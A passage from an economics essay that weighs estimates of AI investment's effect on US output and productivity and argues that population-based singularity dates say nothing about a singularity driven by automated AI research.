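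The return effect on output is small so far. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the building boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending above its earlier trend was 1.3 percent of GDP, but most of it went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output.

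These are effects on demand, of the kind that building anything expensive would have. They don't include any gain in productivity, which the feedback needs. Furman thinks there are signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect, and attribute most of the recent improvement in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. These figures show that the economic loop has barely begun to operate, but most firms still use AI little or not at all, so we can't infer much from them about an economy in which AI does most of the work.

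### A different cause and a separate date

An AI singularity around 2050 would not show that Johansen and Sornette had been right. They fitted their curve to population up to 1998, and population left that curve for reasons unrelated to AI. An AI singularity would come from hardware, software and research exponents that their data contain no information about. Roodman's date of 2047 has the same limitation, because he obtained it from past output.

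A model in which AI supplies a new kind of L would have much the same form as their equations, which already include research. But the constants and starting values would be different for artificial researchers, and so would the critical time. Zhang and colleagues also treat a singularity in AI and one in the growth of cities and economies as different phenomena. They think the two might fall in the same period, but call the coincidence "plausible—though not established".

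In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the singularity comes within six years of the automation of software research, whenever that happens. If the delay were the full six years, automation in 2030 would put the singularity in 2036, and automation in 2060 would put it in 2066. With the same delay, a singularity in 2052 would require automation in 2046, and two thousand years of population data provide no evidence about whether that will happen.
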